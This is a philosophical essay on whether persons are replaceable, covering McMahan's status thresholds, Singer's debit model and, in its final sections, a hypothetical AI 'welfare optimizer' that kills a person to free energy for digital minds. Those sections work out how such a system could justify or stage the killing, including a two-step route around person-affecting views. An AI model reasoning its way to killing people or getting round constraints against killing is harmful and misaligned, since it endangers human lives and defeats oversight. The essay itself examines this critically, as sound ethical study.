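If the constraint grows stronger with psychological capacities, it might seem worse to kill a brilliant person than a dull one. In his earlier theory, McMahan tried to avoid this implication with a single threshold of capacity. Below it, the wrongness of killing depended on the victim's interests. Above it, everyone had equal worth, and all wrongful killings were equally wrong, other things being equal. The philosopher Tim Mulgan objected that capacities come in degrees and can't support such a sharp boundary, and McMahan said Mulgan was obviously right.

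In 2008, McMahan replied by adding a second threshold. Beings below the lower threshold can be sacrificed for the greater good. Between the two, the constraint against killing gradually strengthens, and above the upper one it is at full strength and equal for all. A child therefore doesn't become equal all at once. But young children and some adults with severe cognitive disabilities fall into the middle group, along with some higher animals. McMahan accepts this and doubts that any morally important feature separates all human beings from all animals.

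The upper threshold is still a problem because two people on either side of it could differ only slightly, yet it is supposed to forbid sacrificing the one above for any number of those just below. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, argues that any such line is arbitrary and that an intermediate status doesn't solve the problem. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* goes further, arguing that we can't consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that persons are superior to animals.

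Without an upper threshold, status would keep rising with ability. McMahan called that view elitist and "profoundly counterintuitive", and warned that people would abuse it even if it were true. In 2021 he acknowledged that fully graded status conflicts with widely accepted ideals of equality, but did not resolve the conflict. In 2025 he again wrote that status is a matter of degree, but he didn't say whether it stops rising at some level. He would have to justify any such threshold, but without one, it would take fewer new lives to justify killing some persons than others.

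## Whether new satisfied desires can make up for a frustrated one

As a utilitarian, Singer couldn't appeal to a constraint against killing, so he relied on the student's desire to go on living. H. L. A. Hart, reviewing *Practical Ethics* in 1980, doubted that this was enough. Preference utilitarians already allow other people's desires to outweigh a person's desire to live. In a passage that Singer quotes, Hart asked why existing desires couldn't also be "outweighed by new preferences created to take their place".

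Suppose that the student's desires, weighted by strength, total 60, and that she will satisfy 57 of this if she lives. Someone could instead kill her and create a successor whose desires would total 100, of which 95 would be satisfied. If we add up only satisfied desires, replacing the student is better by 95 to 57.

If we also subtract unmet desires, including those the killing frustrates, the student becomes harder to replace. But as long as new satisfied desires count in favor of replacing her, enough of them will still outweigh her loss. Sparing her gives 57 satisfied desires minus 3 unmet ones, or 54. Replacing her gives the successor's 95 satisfied desires minus the successor's 5 unmet ones and the student's 60, or 30, so the student should live. But if the successor had twice as many desires, met in the same proportion, replacing the student would give 120, which is more than the 54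 from sparing her.

### The debit model

Singer replied that creating a new desire and then satisfying it has no positive value. If we imagine having an unsatisfied desire, we want it satisfied, because that is what having a desire means. It is much less clear that we would want somebody to give us a new desire and then satisfy it. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there will be plenty of water to drink. We may take a walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, but only because we already want the pleasure of eating hungrily.

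Derek Parfit makes the same point with the example of an addictive drug. Somebody gets you addicted to a drug that brings no pleasure, then gives you a lifetime's supply. You wake every morning with a very strong desire for the drug and satisfy it at once. Over the years you satisfy thousands of extra desires, but your life doesn't seem to have improved.

Singer's debit model therefore treats desires as debts in a moral ledger, where the best possible balance is zero.

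| | Student's unmet desires | Successor's unmet desires | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare the student | 3 | – | −3 |
| Kill and replace her | 60 | 5 | −65 |

Even a successor who got everything she wanted would leave the balance at −60, and ten successors like the one in the table would lower it to −110. If the debit model is right, it is a complete reply to Hart, because adding new people can't improve the balance.

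Mark Bernstein, commenting on Singer's chapter, raised the challenge again by imagining a near-clone of himself who could exist only after his death and would satisfy more of his own desires than Bernstein would have satisfied of his. Singer answered that each of the newcomer's desires would create a debt, and satisfying it would only cancel that debt. He added that he couldn't see why it mattered that the newcomer was a clone. It might matter if Bernstein wanted a certain book to exist, no matter who wrote it, because a clone with the same ambition could satisfy that desire after his death. But the clone couldn't satisfy Bernstein's desire to write the book himself, or to see his own family again.

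The examples of thirst and appetite support the ledger model less than they first seem to. In the 1993 edition, Singer wrote that the value of creating and satisfying a desire depends on whether the whole experience is desirable. In *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, the philosopher Ingmar Persson noted that this sounds like classical utilitarianism and found it hard to reconcile with the ledger. If a pleasant experience can make a new desire worth having, some new desires leave a balance above zero.

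By 2011, Singer had reworded the sentence to require that the experience be desirable in terms of our other longstanding preferences. This removes the suggestion of hedonism, but a person who doesn't exist yet has no longstanding preferences. So although we can use the test to decide whether to take a walk before dinner, we can't use it to decide whether to create someone whose desires will be satisfied.

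### Every life ends in debt

The debit model seemed to solve several other problems. A miserable child would have many desires that nobody could satisfy, so its parents would open debts they couldn't cancel. A happy child's debts would be canceled as its life went on, so its parents would do nothing good or bad by having it. This is the procreation asymmetry that Narveson and Frick tried to explain. The model also implies that the second of Parfit's two women acts wrongly, because she could have waited and had a child with fewer unmet desires, and that Business as Usual is wrong for the same reason.

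But nobody satisfies every desire. The student's successor has a very good life by ordinary standards, yet her balance at the end is −5. If nobody had created her, the balance would have been 0. On this model, creating her is therefore wrong, other things being equal, and so is creating anyone else. Singer himself concluded that the model implies it would have been better if none of us had been born. The model doesn't even support the asymmetry, since it implies that having a happy child is wrong too, though less wrong than having a miserable one.

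The model also favors people who want very little, so parents who followed it would hope for a child with few interests. Someone whose desires have a total weight of 20, of which 18 is satisfied, ends at −2. Someone with a full and ambitious life, whose desires have a total weight of 1,000, might satisfy 980 and end at −20.

Singer introduced the model to explain why we shouldn't kill the student, but it could imply that we should, because he applied it to new desires in existing people as well as to new people. Suppose that the desires she will form over the next fifty years if she lives have a total weight of 1,200, and that a twentieth of this is never satisfied. Her later life then adds 60 to her debts, and sparing her leaves a balance of −63, while killing her without replacing her leaves −60. If her desire to live were strong enough, sparing her would have the better balance, unless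 she also lived long enough for her additional unsatisfied desires to outweigh it.

### Three universes

Singer's remedy was to also count value that doesn't depend on preferences. He explained why with three imaginary universes. In the *Nonsentient Universe*, nothing feels anything. In the *Happy Sheep Universe*, the only sentient beings are sheep with plenty of grass, which raise their lambs and then die quickly and without suffering. In the *Peopled Universe*, several billion people enjoy love, friendship and meaningful work, and create music and literature as good as Mozart's and Shakespeare's. They prevent or relieve many kinds of suffering, but they are mortal and can't satisfy all their desires.

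Suppose the Peopled Universe contains five billion people, each with 20 units of happiness and 5 units of unmet desires, and the Happy Sheep Universe contains five billion sheep, each with 2 units of happiness and no unmet desires. The totals, in billions of units, are as follows.

| | Unmet desires | Happiness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsentient Universe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Happy Sheep Universe | 0 | 10 | 10 |
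| Peopled Universe | −25 | 100 | 75 |

The Peopled Universe is the worst of the three if only desires count, but it can be the best if happiness counts too. Singer considered it obvious that both inhabited universes are better than the empty one. For a hedonist, whether the universe with people is better than the one with sheep depends on which has the larger surplus of pleasure, and on whether we agree with Mill that some human pleasures are better in kind. Singer allowed that love, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty might, like pleasure, have value that doesn't depend on preferences.

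Hare had hoped to reach a similar result without a second kind of value. Because we enjoy our lives, he argued, we are glad that our parents didn't abort us, so other things being equal we shouldn't abort a fetus that would grow into someone who enjoys life. Singer thought this confused satisfying a desire someone already has with creating a desire in order to satisfy it. Imagining being a thirsty person gives us a reason to give that person water, but no reason to make other people thirsty so that we can give them water too. He concluded that we can't use preferences to show that the Peopled Universe is better than the empty one, and that if it is better, something else must make it so.

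Singer admitted that he had no argument to persuade someone who disagreed about the universes. A preference utilitarian could say that the empty universe is just as good as the populated one, and that we are reluctant to believe this because we evolved an instinct to reproduce and care for our young. Narveson came close to this view in his comment on the chapter. He denied that any value is independent of preferences, and thought that people who prefer an empty universe have strange tastes but aren't mistaken about anything. If he is right, Singer's remedy fails and the debit model still implies that nobody should have children.

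The remedy also left Singer with two values to weigh against each other, a problem that a utilitarian with only one value doesn't have. He conceded that it isn't easy to see how to proceed when the two clash.

### How much happiness cancels a debt?

McMahan argues that Singer can't weigh the two values in a way that both protects persons and permits people to have children. If having children is to be permissible, happiness must be able to outweigh the unmet desires in a new life. But then the happiness in enough new lives should also be able to outweigh the student's frustrated desire to live.

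Suppose that one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of unmet desire. A new life with 20 units of happiness and 5 of unmet desire is then worth 15, so creating it is good. The student has 12 units of happiness and 3 of unmet desire ahead of her, so sparing her is worth 9. Killing her counts as −60, and each successor adds 15. Four successors bring the total to 0, and a fifth brings it to 15, which is more than 9, so five replacements are enough.

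Singer could say that happiness counts for less than this. Here is what happens if we reduce its weight.

| Value of one unit of happiness | Value of a new life | Successors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 61 |
| 0.26 | 0.2 | 301 |
| 0.25 | 0 | No number is enough |

The less happiness counts, the safer the student is from being replaced, but she is completely safe only when there is no longer any reason to create a new life. If happiness has a weight below 0.25, creating one is wrong. A weight of exactly 0.25 doesn't protect her either, because some lives are happier than others. At that weight, a life with 40 units of happiness and the same unmet desires would still be worth 5, and thirteen such lives would be enough to replace her.

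The alternative is to give satisfying desires *lexical priority* over happiness, so that no amount of happiness can outweigh a frustrated desire. Creating successors, however many, then can't make up for killing the student. But no amount of happiness can make up for the 5 units of unmet desires in a new life either, so it is wrong to create anyone. In the table of universes, the one with people would again rank last, behind the one with sheep and the empty one.

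This is a powerful argument against a utilitarian, who has to add up gains and losses across different people. It assumes that if a person's happiness can make up for their own unmet desires, it can also make up for somebody else's. Most of us accept some hardship for a greater benefit to ourselves, but think it quite different to impose hardship on one person for another's greater benefit.

Singer had already conceded part of the point. Commenting on his chapter, Leslie Francis wrote that a utilitarian must surely allow larger credits to outweigh debits, unless a frustrated desire has some absolute weight, which she found implausible. In his reply on the National Humanities Center's site in 2011, Singer agreed. He said he had meant only that we don't make up for killing somebody by creating another being whose life is *as good*, which was enough to defeat the replaceability argument as he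 understood it. He accepted that this claim didn't rule out killing a being because another with "a much better life" would take its place.

In the same set of replies, Singer told Bernstein that a clone with more satisfied desires couldn't make up for Bernstein's death. The two answers are consistent only if the much better life is better in some other way, such as by being happier. If one unit of happiness again counts as much as one unit of unmet desire, a single successor would need at least 75 units of happiness to replace the student, since 75 minus 65 is 10 and sparing the student gives 9. McMahan's argument shows that enough ordinary successors could replace a person, but under Singer's concession one extraordinary successor could be enough.

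### Desires that give us a reason to live

McMahan also thinks the debit model gets the value of desires wrong. He uses Bernard Williams's distinction between *conditional* and *categorical* desires. Conditional desires matter only if we are going to be alive. Someone who expects to live through the afternoon has reason to want water, but nobody stays alive in order to drink it. Categorical desires, such as wanting to raise a child or finish a novel, give us a reason to go on living.

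McMahan accepts that the debit model fits many conditional desires, with the reservation that drinking when very thirsty can be intensely pleasant. But he thinks the model fails for categorical desires. We begin life without any desires and at first acquire only conditional ones, so every ambition an adult has was once new. If forming an ambition and achieving it never added up to more than zero, no achievement could make anyone's life good.

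Suppose a woman had no interest in music at five, longed to play the violin at fifteen, and plays in an orchestra at thirty. On the debit model, her longing created a debt that her success has at best canceled. If there are still pieces she wants to play but never will, the model implies that she would have been better off without the longing, which few violinists would accept.

Singer could say that her new desire served an older one, such as the desire for an interesting life. McMahan replies that this leaves the theory without content. If a good life consists in satisfying our desires, but satisfying a new desire isn't good for us, it isn't clear what someone who wants a good life should want. We would also have no reason to want new desires, since we would only risk frustrating them.

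McMahan adds that trying to get what we want is often good in itself. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought that people who can satisfy every whim without effort lose "an essential ingredient of happiness". If Russell is right, an unmet desire isn't always bad.

These objections are very strong against Singer's 1993 version of the model, which relied on desires alone, but weaker against his 2011 version. Singer could then say that playing in the orchestra is good because the violinist enjoys it, or because music has value of its own, even though satisfying her desire only cancels a debt. But this makes the desire less important, and Singer's protection for persons depended on the special importance of their desires. If the violinist's career is valuable for its happiness and music, another violinist could supply as much of both.

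### The desires of people who already exist

The debit model answers only the second half of Hart's challenge. Hart began from the fact that the desires of *existing* people can outweigh a person's desire to live, which Singer never denied. Suppose a hundred existing people each have a desire of weight 1 that only the student's death would satisfy. Sparing her leaves a balance of −103 and killing her leaves −60, so killing her gives the better balance even if nobody creates a replacement.

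R. G. Frey raised a version of this objection in his comment on Singer's chapter. If millions of people came to want your death intensely, he asked, how could your own desire to live outweigh all of theirs? Singer replied that at the most fundamental level every desire counts, including the sadist's. But he argued that victims suffer far more than sadists lose by being stopped, so we are right to build laws and attitudes that give sadistic desires no weight in everyday decisions. This answer is reasonable for torture but less convincing for a painless killing in secret, where the victim doesn't suffer and the laws and attitudes may never apply.

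Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, makes this a general objection to Singer. In theory, Singer can't rule out that one self-conscious being might have stronger desires that only killing another would satisfy. Zuolo mainly examines the 1993 edition, which he considers the most coherent version of the argument from desires. He quotes Suzanne Uniacke, who pointed out that if killing is wrong because it prevents people from fulfilling their desires, then the strength of a desire counts against killing only when the person would otherwise have fulfilled it.

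Uniacke's point affects the ledger too. Suppose another student also has desires with a total weight of 60, but only 10 units would ever be satisfied, because the rest are for things she can't achieve. Sparing her leaves −50 and killing her leaves −60. Her death makes the total only 10 worse, although she may want to go on living as much as anyone does. If one existing person had a desire of weight 11 that only her death would satisfy, that could be enough reason to kill her. When most people say that a person can't be replaced, they don't have in mind a protection that weakens when her hopes are likely to fail.

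Zuolo thinks that Singer's later hedonism does no better. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defended *esoteric morality*, the idea that it can be right to do something secretly even though it would be wrong to do it or recommend it openly. According to Zuolo, they don't show that esoteric morality would seldom override the ordinary rule against killing. Hare's archangel raises a similar problem, but here even a well-informed human being who could reliably keep the killing secret might be justified in overriding the rule.

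### How one could still defend Singer

A defender could first keep Singer's claim as limited as he made it in 2011. Creating one equally good life would then make up for killing a fish but not for killing the student, though something else might still justify killing her. According to Sebo, Shelly Kagan agrees that preference utilitarians can draw this line between mere animals and persons. But on the total view, which Kagan prefers, the interests of everyone who will or might exist count "symmetrically", in his word. If we extended this symmetry from pleasure and pain to desires, a new person's satisfied desires would count as credits and Hart's challenge would return. To combine these views, Kagan therefore seems to need a reason to treat desires differently from pleasures.

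The debit model was supposed to provide that reason, but a defender doesn't need it. They can say that we should satisfy the desires that people have or will have anyway, and that creating new satisfied desires is neutral. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes such views as "preference-affecting". They apply Narveson's slogan about people to desires, and they still give the right answer about Parfit's drug.

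McMahan suggests that Singer could combine a view of this kind with preference-independent value. On the combined view, satisfying a desire would be a positive good for somebody who exists or will exist anyway. The desires of a person we might create would give us no reason for or against creating her, but her happiness or misery would. Her few unmet desires would no longer count as debts, so having children would not be wrong. The suffering of a miserable child would still be a reason not to create that child.

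This improves considerably on the debit model, as the earlier figures show. Because new people no longer start with debts, happiness can count for very little without making it wrong to create anyone. If a unit of happiness is worth a thousandth of a unit of desire, a new life with 20 units of happiness is still worth creating, but it would take 2,851 such lives to make up for killing the student. Giving happiness less weight would raise the number further. McMahan thinks that on such a view the conditions for replacing a person are unlikely to arise in practice. But he points out that without a constraint against killing, creating enough happy people, or even happy animals, would still make up for killing a person.

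Persson's later book *Inclusive Ethics* challenges the claim that new satisfied desires are neutral. He argues that people who never exist are merely possible beings, and that nonexistence is worse for them than a good life. If so, creating a person whose desires will be satisfied benefits somebody, and it is harder to explain why that benefit shouldn't count. In *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, Bykvist and Campbell describe Persson's claim as seemingly paradoxical. It also faces the same objection as Holtug's view that we can benefit from coming into existence. A defender of Singer who rejects Persson's claim can still treat new satisfied desires as neutral.

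In *Un Singer peut-il en remplacer un autre ?*, Delon (2016) doubts that the line would then stay where Singer drew it. He argues that reasons concerning a particular existing being are usually stronger than impersonal reasons to add happiness to the world. He thinks an animal's future pleasures give us reasons of the stronger kind, whether or not the animal has ever thought about its future. If Singer gives the student priority because she already exists and has something to lose, a fish with happy years ahead seems to deserve some priority too. To keep the fish replaceable, a defender has to say that an existing being's desires have priority over the happiness of new beings but its future happiness doesn't.

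A defender who wants to rule out replacing persons altogether could now give existing desires lexical priority over new happiness. This no longer makes procreation wrong in itself, because the new person's unmet desires don't count against creating her. But it gives trivial desires far too much weight. Under Business as Usual, our wish for cheap flights would outweigh any amount of extra happiness for the people of later centuries, since who those people are depends on what we choose. The defender could reserve priority for the desire to go on living, which would protect the student without giving priority to the wish for cheap flights. She would then have to explain why this desire deserves priority over any amount of new happiness when the desire to finish a life's work, which some people care about more than staying alive, does not.

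## Replacing a person when new minds are cheap

In the examples so far, killing someone has made room for few new lives. When a farmer sells a pig for slaughter, the sale pays for the next pig and frees a place in the pen, so one death makes room for about one life at a time. Killing the student makes room for even fewer, since people take so long to raise. A theory that requires thousands of happy successors to make up for her death would therefore not justify killing her in practice.

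A person's position would be different if an AI system controlled the resources that keep her alive. Suppose the system were a *welfare optimizer*, an imaginary system that always chooses the act it expects to produce the most total welfare. It could replace her with minds running on computers instead of with another person, if such minds could be conscious. Heating her home, growing her food and making the things she uses take energy and materials that could be used to build and run those computers. If each mind needed much less energy than she does, keeping her alive would mean doing without a large number of them.

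### Why digital minds might need so little

In 1974 Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human lives, but pointed out that enough additional lives would have a similar effect. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that computers could supply both more lives and better ones. They call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human does, and describe several ways a digital mind could become one.

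The first is copying. A human pregnancy takes nine months and produces a baby, whereas a computer with free capacity could start a copy of a mature digital mind at once. But *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for Arb Research, points out that digital minds could be numerous without being efficient. A billion of them could have more total welfare than a million humans even if each used more energy than a human. Copying therefore affects how quickly an optimizer could replace someone, but not how many minds that person's resources could support.

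The number of digital minds that could be supported depends on their cost of living. They wouldn't need housing or transport, and bad weather, disease and aging wouldn't affect them. Shulman and Bostrom also expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body.

Digital minds could also run fast. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than we do. They hold that subjective time matters rather than clock time. However, a mind that runs twice as fast needs roughly twice the hardware, so speed alone doesn't produce more experience for the same energy. Speed still matters because an *existing* digital mind could use extra resources to live through more subjective years in the same calendar time,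 which a human can't do by doubling her income.

Pleasure might be easier to produce as well. Our pleasures evolved to motivate useful behavior, so we enjoy food less once we are full, and we get bored with almost everything else. A designer could leave out such limits. More speculatively, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital pleasures could be more intense than any of ours. Our worst pains may have evolved to be stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them by nearly as much. Designers wouldn't have to preserve this imbalance. The Arb Research post doubts that we can say what makes one mind's pleasure more intense than another's. It also suggests that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a good life needs variety,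 but not for a hedonistic optimizer.

If welfare consists in satisfied desires, a designer could give a digital mind desires that are trivially easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a desire that at least fourteen stars exist and a desire that somebody press a certain red button at least once. Some philosophers think welfare doesn't depend on unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. But a digital mind could also want friendship, knowledge and achievement, and a virtual world could cheaply supply close equivalents.

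Finally, designers could choose the size of the mind. Many tiny minds would be the most efficient if halving a mind's size reduced its welfare by less than half, while a few enormous minds would be if it reduced welfare by more than half. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if minds of about human size were best. The same question came up earlier about people and mice, but nobody could breed a mouse of any size they chose.

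### Whether they would have any welfare

All of this depends on digital minds having welfare. If welfare requires consciousness and the machines aren't conscious, an optimizer that killed a person to run them would create no welfare to make up for the death.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Their median estimates were a 90 percent chance that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience, 73 percent that such a system would ever exist, and 50 percent that one would exist by 2050. The median probability that a computer could have welfare *without* subjective experience was 10 percent. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

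The same respondents were skeptical about super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 percent. But the question covered only capacity, so it left out digital minds that are no happier than a human but run on a hundredth of the energy, which would also be super-beneficiaries in Shulman and Bostrom's sense. About a fifth of respondents expected digital minds to have negative welfare overall. If they are right about the minds that companies will build, creating more of those minds would make things worse, though an optimizer that could choose the design would choose happy ones.

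Research published in 2026 has not settled whether AI systems are conscious. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combined thirteen perspectives on consciousness and found that the evidence weighed against consciousness in 2024 language models, though not decisively. Under the same method, the evidence strongly favored consciousness in chickens. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a similar model for current language models. Its output ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories the user found plausible and how they read the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues stress that this spread shows how much the assumptions matter and is not an established range of probabilities.

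Others are more confident. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, cite neuroscientific evidence that intelligence isn't enough for subjective experience. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, thinks we can no longer reasonably dismiss the possibility that the leading systems are conscious. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes deliberately building networks that are unlikely to be conscious. If that worked, and if welfare requires consciousness, such networks could do a person's work, but creating them could not make up for the welfare lost by killing that person.

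### One human month, ten digital years

Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. They call this "a powerful argument for favoring" the digital minds "in a situation of scarcity". If the student has 50 years ahead of her, the energy she will use could support 120 digital minds for the same 50 years, or 6,000 years of digital life.

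One might try to protect the student by giving extra weight to the welfare of persons who already exist. The table is based on the assumptions that a month of digital life is as good as a month of human life and that the optimizer multiplies the value of her life by a fixed weight.

| Weight on existing persons | At 120 to 1 | Halvings of digital cost before she loses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | She loses | 0 |
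| 1,000 | She is safe | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | She is safe | 14 |
| 1,000,000,000 | She is safe | 23 |

A weight of 50, which already seems very generous, fails at once. A weight of 1,000 fails when digital minds cost a ninth as much, because the ratio is then 1,080 to 1. Multiplying the weight by another thousand delays the failure by only nine or ten halvings of the cost. Computing has physical limits, so the cost can't keep halving forever, and some enormous weight might hold. But the effective ratio also depends on how happy the minds are. If digital minds were ten times as happy as humans, it would be 1,200 to 1, and the weight of 1,000 would fail without any fall in cost.

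The Arb Research post objects that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would need fewer resources than humans to stay alive. A rough calculation shows that how many digital minds could replace one person depends on how efficient those minds are and how much energy the person's death would save. The average person worldwide uses something like 2,400 watts, including fuel, electricity and industry. One participant in Caviola and Saad's survey assumed that a digital mind would need about a million billion operations per second, which a leading AI chip of 2023 could perform on about 700 watts. On these figures, one person's energy could sustain three digital minds. If digital minds became as efficient as the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, it could sustain 120, which happens to match the hypothetical. But if killing the person saved only the 100 or so watts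 that the body uses, the energy saved would sustain only five such minds. Nobody knows how much computation a mind needs, so even the estimate of three could be wrong by a large factor.

A welfare optimizer could favor replacing the student even if it doubted that digital minds were conscious, because it acts on *expected* welfare. Suppose that digital minds would be as happy as humans if they were conscious and would have no welfare if they weren't. At 120 to 1, the optimizer would favor them if it thought they had more than a 1 in 120 chance, or about 0.8 percent, of being conscious. At 1 percent, their expected welfare would be 1.2 times what the student loses. Neither Shulman and Bostrom nor the 2026 studies draw this conclusion, but it follows from the arithmetic. The optimizer would have some reason to wait, since it could learn more about consciousness and couldn't undo the killing,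 but it would also expect to lose welfare by waiting.

The argument's causal premise still applies. If there is energy to spare, the optimizer can run the digital minds and keep the student. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), which counts systems with traits such as agency and personality whether or not they are conscious, forecasts hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050. Shiller doubts that computing power will be the hard limit and thinks that people's interest in having such systems matters more. As long as demand is the main limit, killing someone frees no resources that anyone would use. But a welfare optimizer would keep adding happy minds after people had as many as they wanted, until energy or something else ran out. From then on, every human would take up resources that could support more of those minds.

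### What the total view requires

On the total view, the optimizer should replace the student as soon as her resources would produce more welfare elsewhere, after allowing for side effects. Suppose each year of life, human or digital, contains 1 unit of welfare. She would lose 50 units and the digital minds would gain 6,000, so replacing her would be wrong only if her family's grief and the loss of her work came to more than 5,950 units. Those losses would be much smaller if the optimizer could also comfort her family or replace her at work.

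If the optimizer knew what would produce the most welfare, it would be in the position of Hare's archangel and wouldn't need a rule against killing. An actual AI system might be confident and wrong. For example, it might mistake fluent talk about happiness for happiness and replace living people with machines that feel nothing. This suggests that even a total utilitarian should want AI systems to have a firm rule against killing people instead of applying the total view directly. But this reason for the rule depends on the system's ignorance, so it would weaken as the system learned more about minds.

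### Replacement in two steps

On the prior-existence view, the happiness that new digital minds would have gives the optimizer no reason to create them, so it shouldn't kill the student to make room for 120 of them, or even 120 million. Shulman and Bostrom object to the strict view, on which an act is good only if it is better for somebody, because of what it implies about climate change. The Arb Research post replies that one can reject that principle and still regard making happy people as neutral. Rejecting the strict view therefore doesn't give the optimizer a reason to create digital minds.

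Once the digital minds exist, however, their welfare counts in full, and "the complications arising from person-affecting principles drop away", as Shulman and Bostrom put it. So an optimizer, or several agents acting separately, could replace a person in two steps.

1. Someone creates 120 digital minds while energy is plentiful. A company might do this because its customers want assistants, without giving any weight to the minds' happiness.
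2. Energy becomes scarce. There is enough to keep either the student or the 120 digital minds going, and the prior-existence view tells the optimizer to prefer the greater welfare of those who already exist.

In the second step, every individual whose welfare counts already exists, so no one is replaced in the strict sense, just as in the choice between the old dairy cow and the calf. Yet the result is the same as if the optimizer had killed the student to create the digital minds.

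An optimizer that followed the prior-existence view and could look ahead would often refuse to create the digital minds itself. At the time of that decision, the student already exists and the minds don't, so it counts her eventual death as a loss and gives the minds' happiness no weight. Shulman and Bostrom note that on such a view we would have a duty *not* to create super-beneficiaries if doing so would harm existing people.

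This foresight helps, but the structure of the view implies that it leaves several gaps. The optimizer can't prevent the first step if somebody else has already taken it. It might also take the step for the sake of existing people. If the digital minds would do work worth 1 unit of welfare to each of a thousand people, that gain of 1,000 would outweigh the student's loss of 50. Finally, the humans who will eventually lose their places may not be born yet. If creating the digital minds would change which humans are born, the optimizer doesn't count their loss when it takes the first step. By the second step those humans exist and count, but the digital minds outnumber them.

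The first step could also involve just one digital mind, which could benefit from everything the student uses by running faster on extra hardware. If it ordinarily ran at human speed and its speed rose in proportion to its energy supply, then at 120 to 1 it could live through ten more years every month. On the prior-existence view, all of that time would count, because the mind that enjoys it already exists.

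Accepting the asymmetry, the view that miserable new lives count and happy ones don't, leaves the second step unchanged and could weaken resistance to the first. Shulman and Bostrom describe a version on which we have no reason to fill the future with happiness but must keep its total welfare above zero. If someone had already created many miserable minds, or was certain to, an optimizer following that version would have a reason to create happy ones to offset them, and using a person's resources might be the most efficient way to do so.

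### Desires that cost nothing to satisfy

Minds that want only fourteen stars would be a serious problem for a theory that gives credit for every satisfied desire. On the earlier figures, sparing the student was worth 54, while killing her left desires with a total weight of 60 unmet. If each digital mind had one desire of weight 20, already satisfied, six of them would add 120 and bring the total after her death to 60. That is more than 54, so the optimizer would kill her and create six minds whose only desires are about stars.

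Singer's debit model avoids this. The desire for fourteen stars creates a debt that the stars immediately cancel, so each new mind ends at zero. Even a billion of them would do nothing to make up for the student's death. This is the model's best result, though Singer wasn't thinking of digital minds when he reached it.

But Singer also came to count happiness as good whether or not anyone wants it, and the digital minds could be happy. They could even make the student easier to replace than human successors would. If happiness has a quarter of the weight of desire, no number of ordinary human successors could replace her. But a digital mind with the same 20 units of happiness and no unmet desires would be worth 5, so thirteen would be enough. If happiness had only a hundredth of the weight, it would take 286. The energy she uses would support 120 digital minds, which is too few, but it would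 support 360, which is enough, if each used a third as much energy.

Singer could still appeal to lexical priority, but this makes it wrong to create ordinary human beings, because some of their desires will go unmet. It would not be wrong to create digital minds whose desires were all satisfied. An optimizer that followed this theory would therefore not kill the student to create new happiness, but it would have reason to create digital minds rather than humans.

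McMahan suggested a version of Singer's view on which new people's desires count neither for nor against creating them. This version does better at first. If happiness has a thousandth of the weight of desire, replacing the student takes 2,851 happy lives. McMahan thought the conditions for replacing a person on such a view were unlikely to arise. At 120 to 1 they haven't arisen, but they would if digital minds became about 24 times cheaper.

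### A constraint that the optimizer need not accept

McMahan's own view gives the student a constraint against killing as well as a strong interest in living. He doesn't discuss AI systems in his article on replaceability, so applying his view to a welfare optimizer requires inference. Her safety would depend on the constraint, because her interest alone would not be enough to protect her. In the earlier figures, six good lives outweighed a person's interest, and the optimizer could create 120.

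A welfare optimizer, by definition, doesn't accept any constraint. If McMahan is right, killing the student would still be wrong, just as a murder is wrong when the murderer is a convinced utilitarian. Perhaps an AI system isn't the kind of agent that can act wrongly, in which case the people who built it and gave it control of her energy supply would be to blame. But the constraint can protect her only if the builders make the system follow it, or if somebody else can stop the system.

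Now suppose they do make the optimizer follow the constraint. McMahan is content if nobody in practice ever has strong enough reasons to override it, which seemed a safe assumption when replacements were scarce. In the earlier illustration, overriding it took a million new lives. At 120 to 1, replacing the student makes only 120 lives possible, so the optimizer would leave her alone. After the cost had halved fourteen times, replacing her would make nearly two million possible. The million is invented, and the real threshold might be far higher or impossible to state as a number. But if the threshold is finite, nobody could say she was safe without knowing how far the cost of creating minds could fall.

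Under the stricter rule that McMahan described in 2008, only preventing a vastly greater harm to other innocent people could justify killing her, so merely possible minds don't count. But if digital minds already exist and will die when the energy runs out, their deaths would harm someone, and enough of those deaths might count as a vastly greater harm, which would make the two-step route available again.

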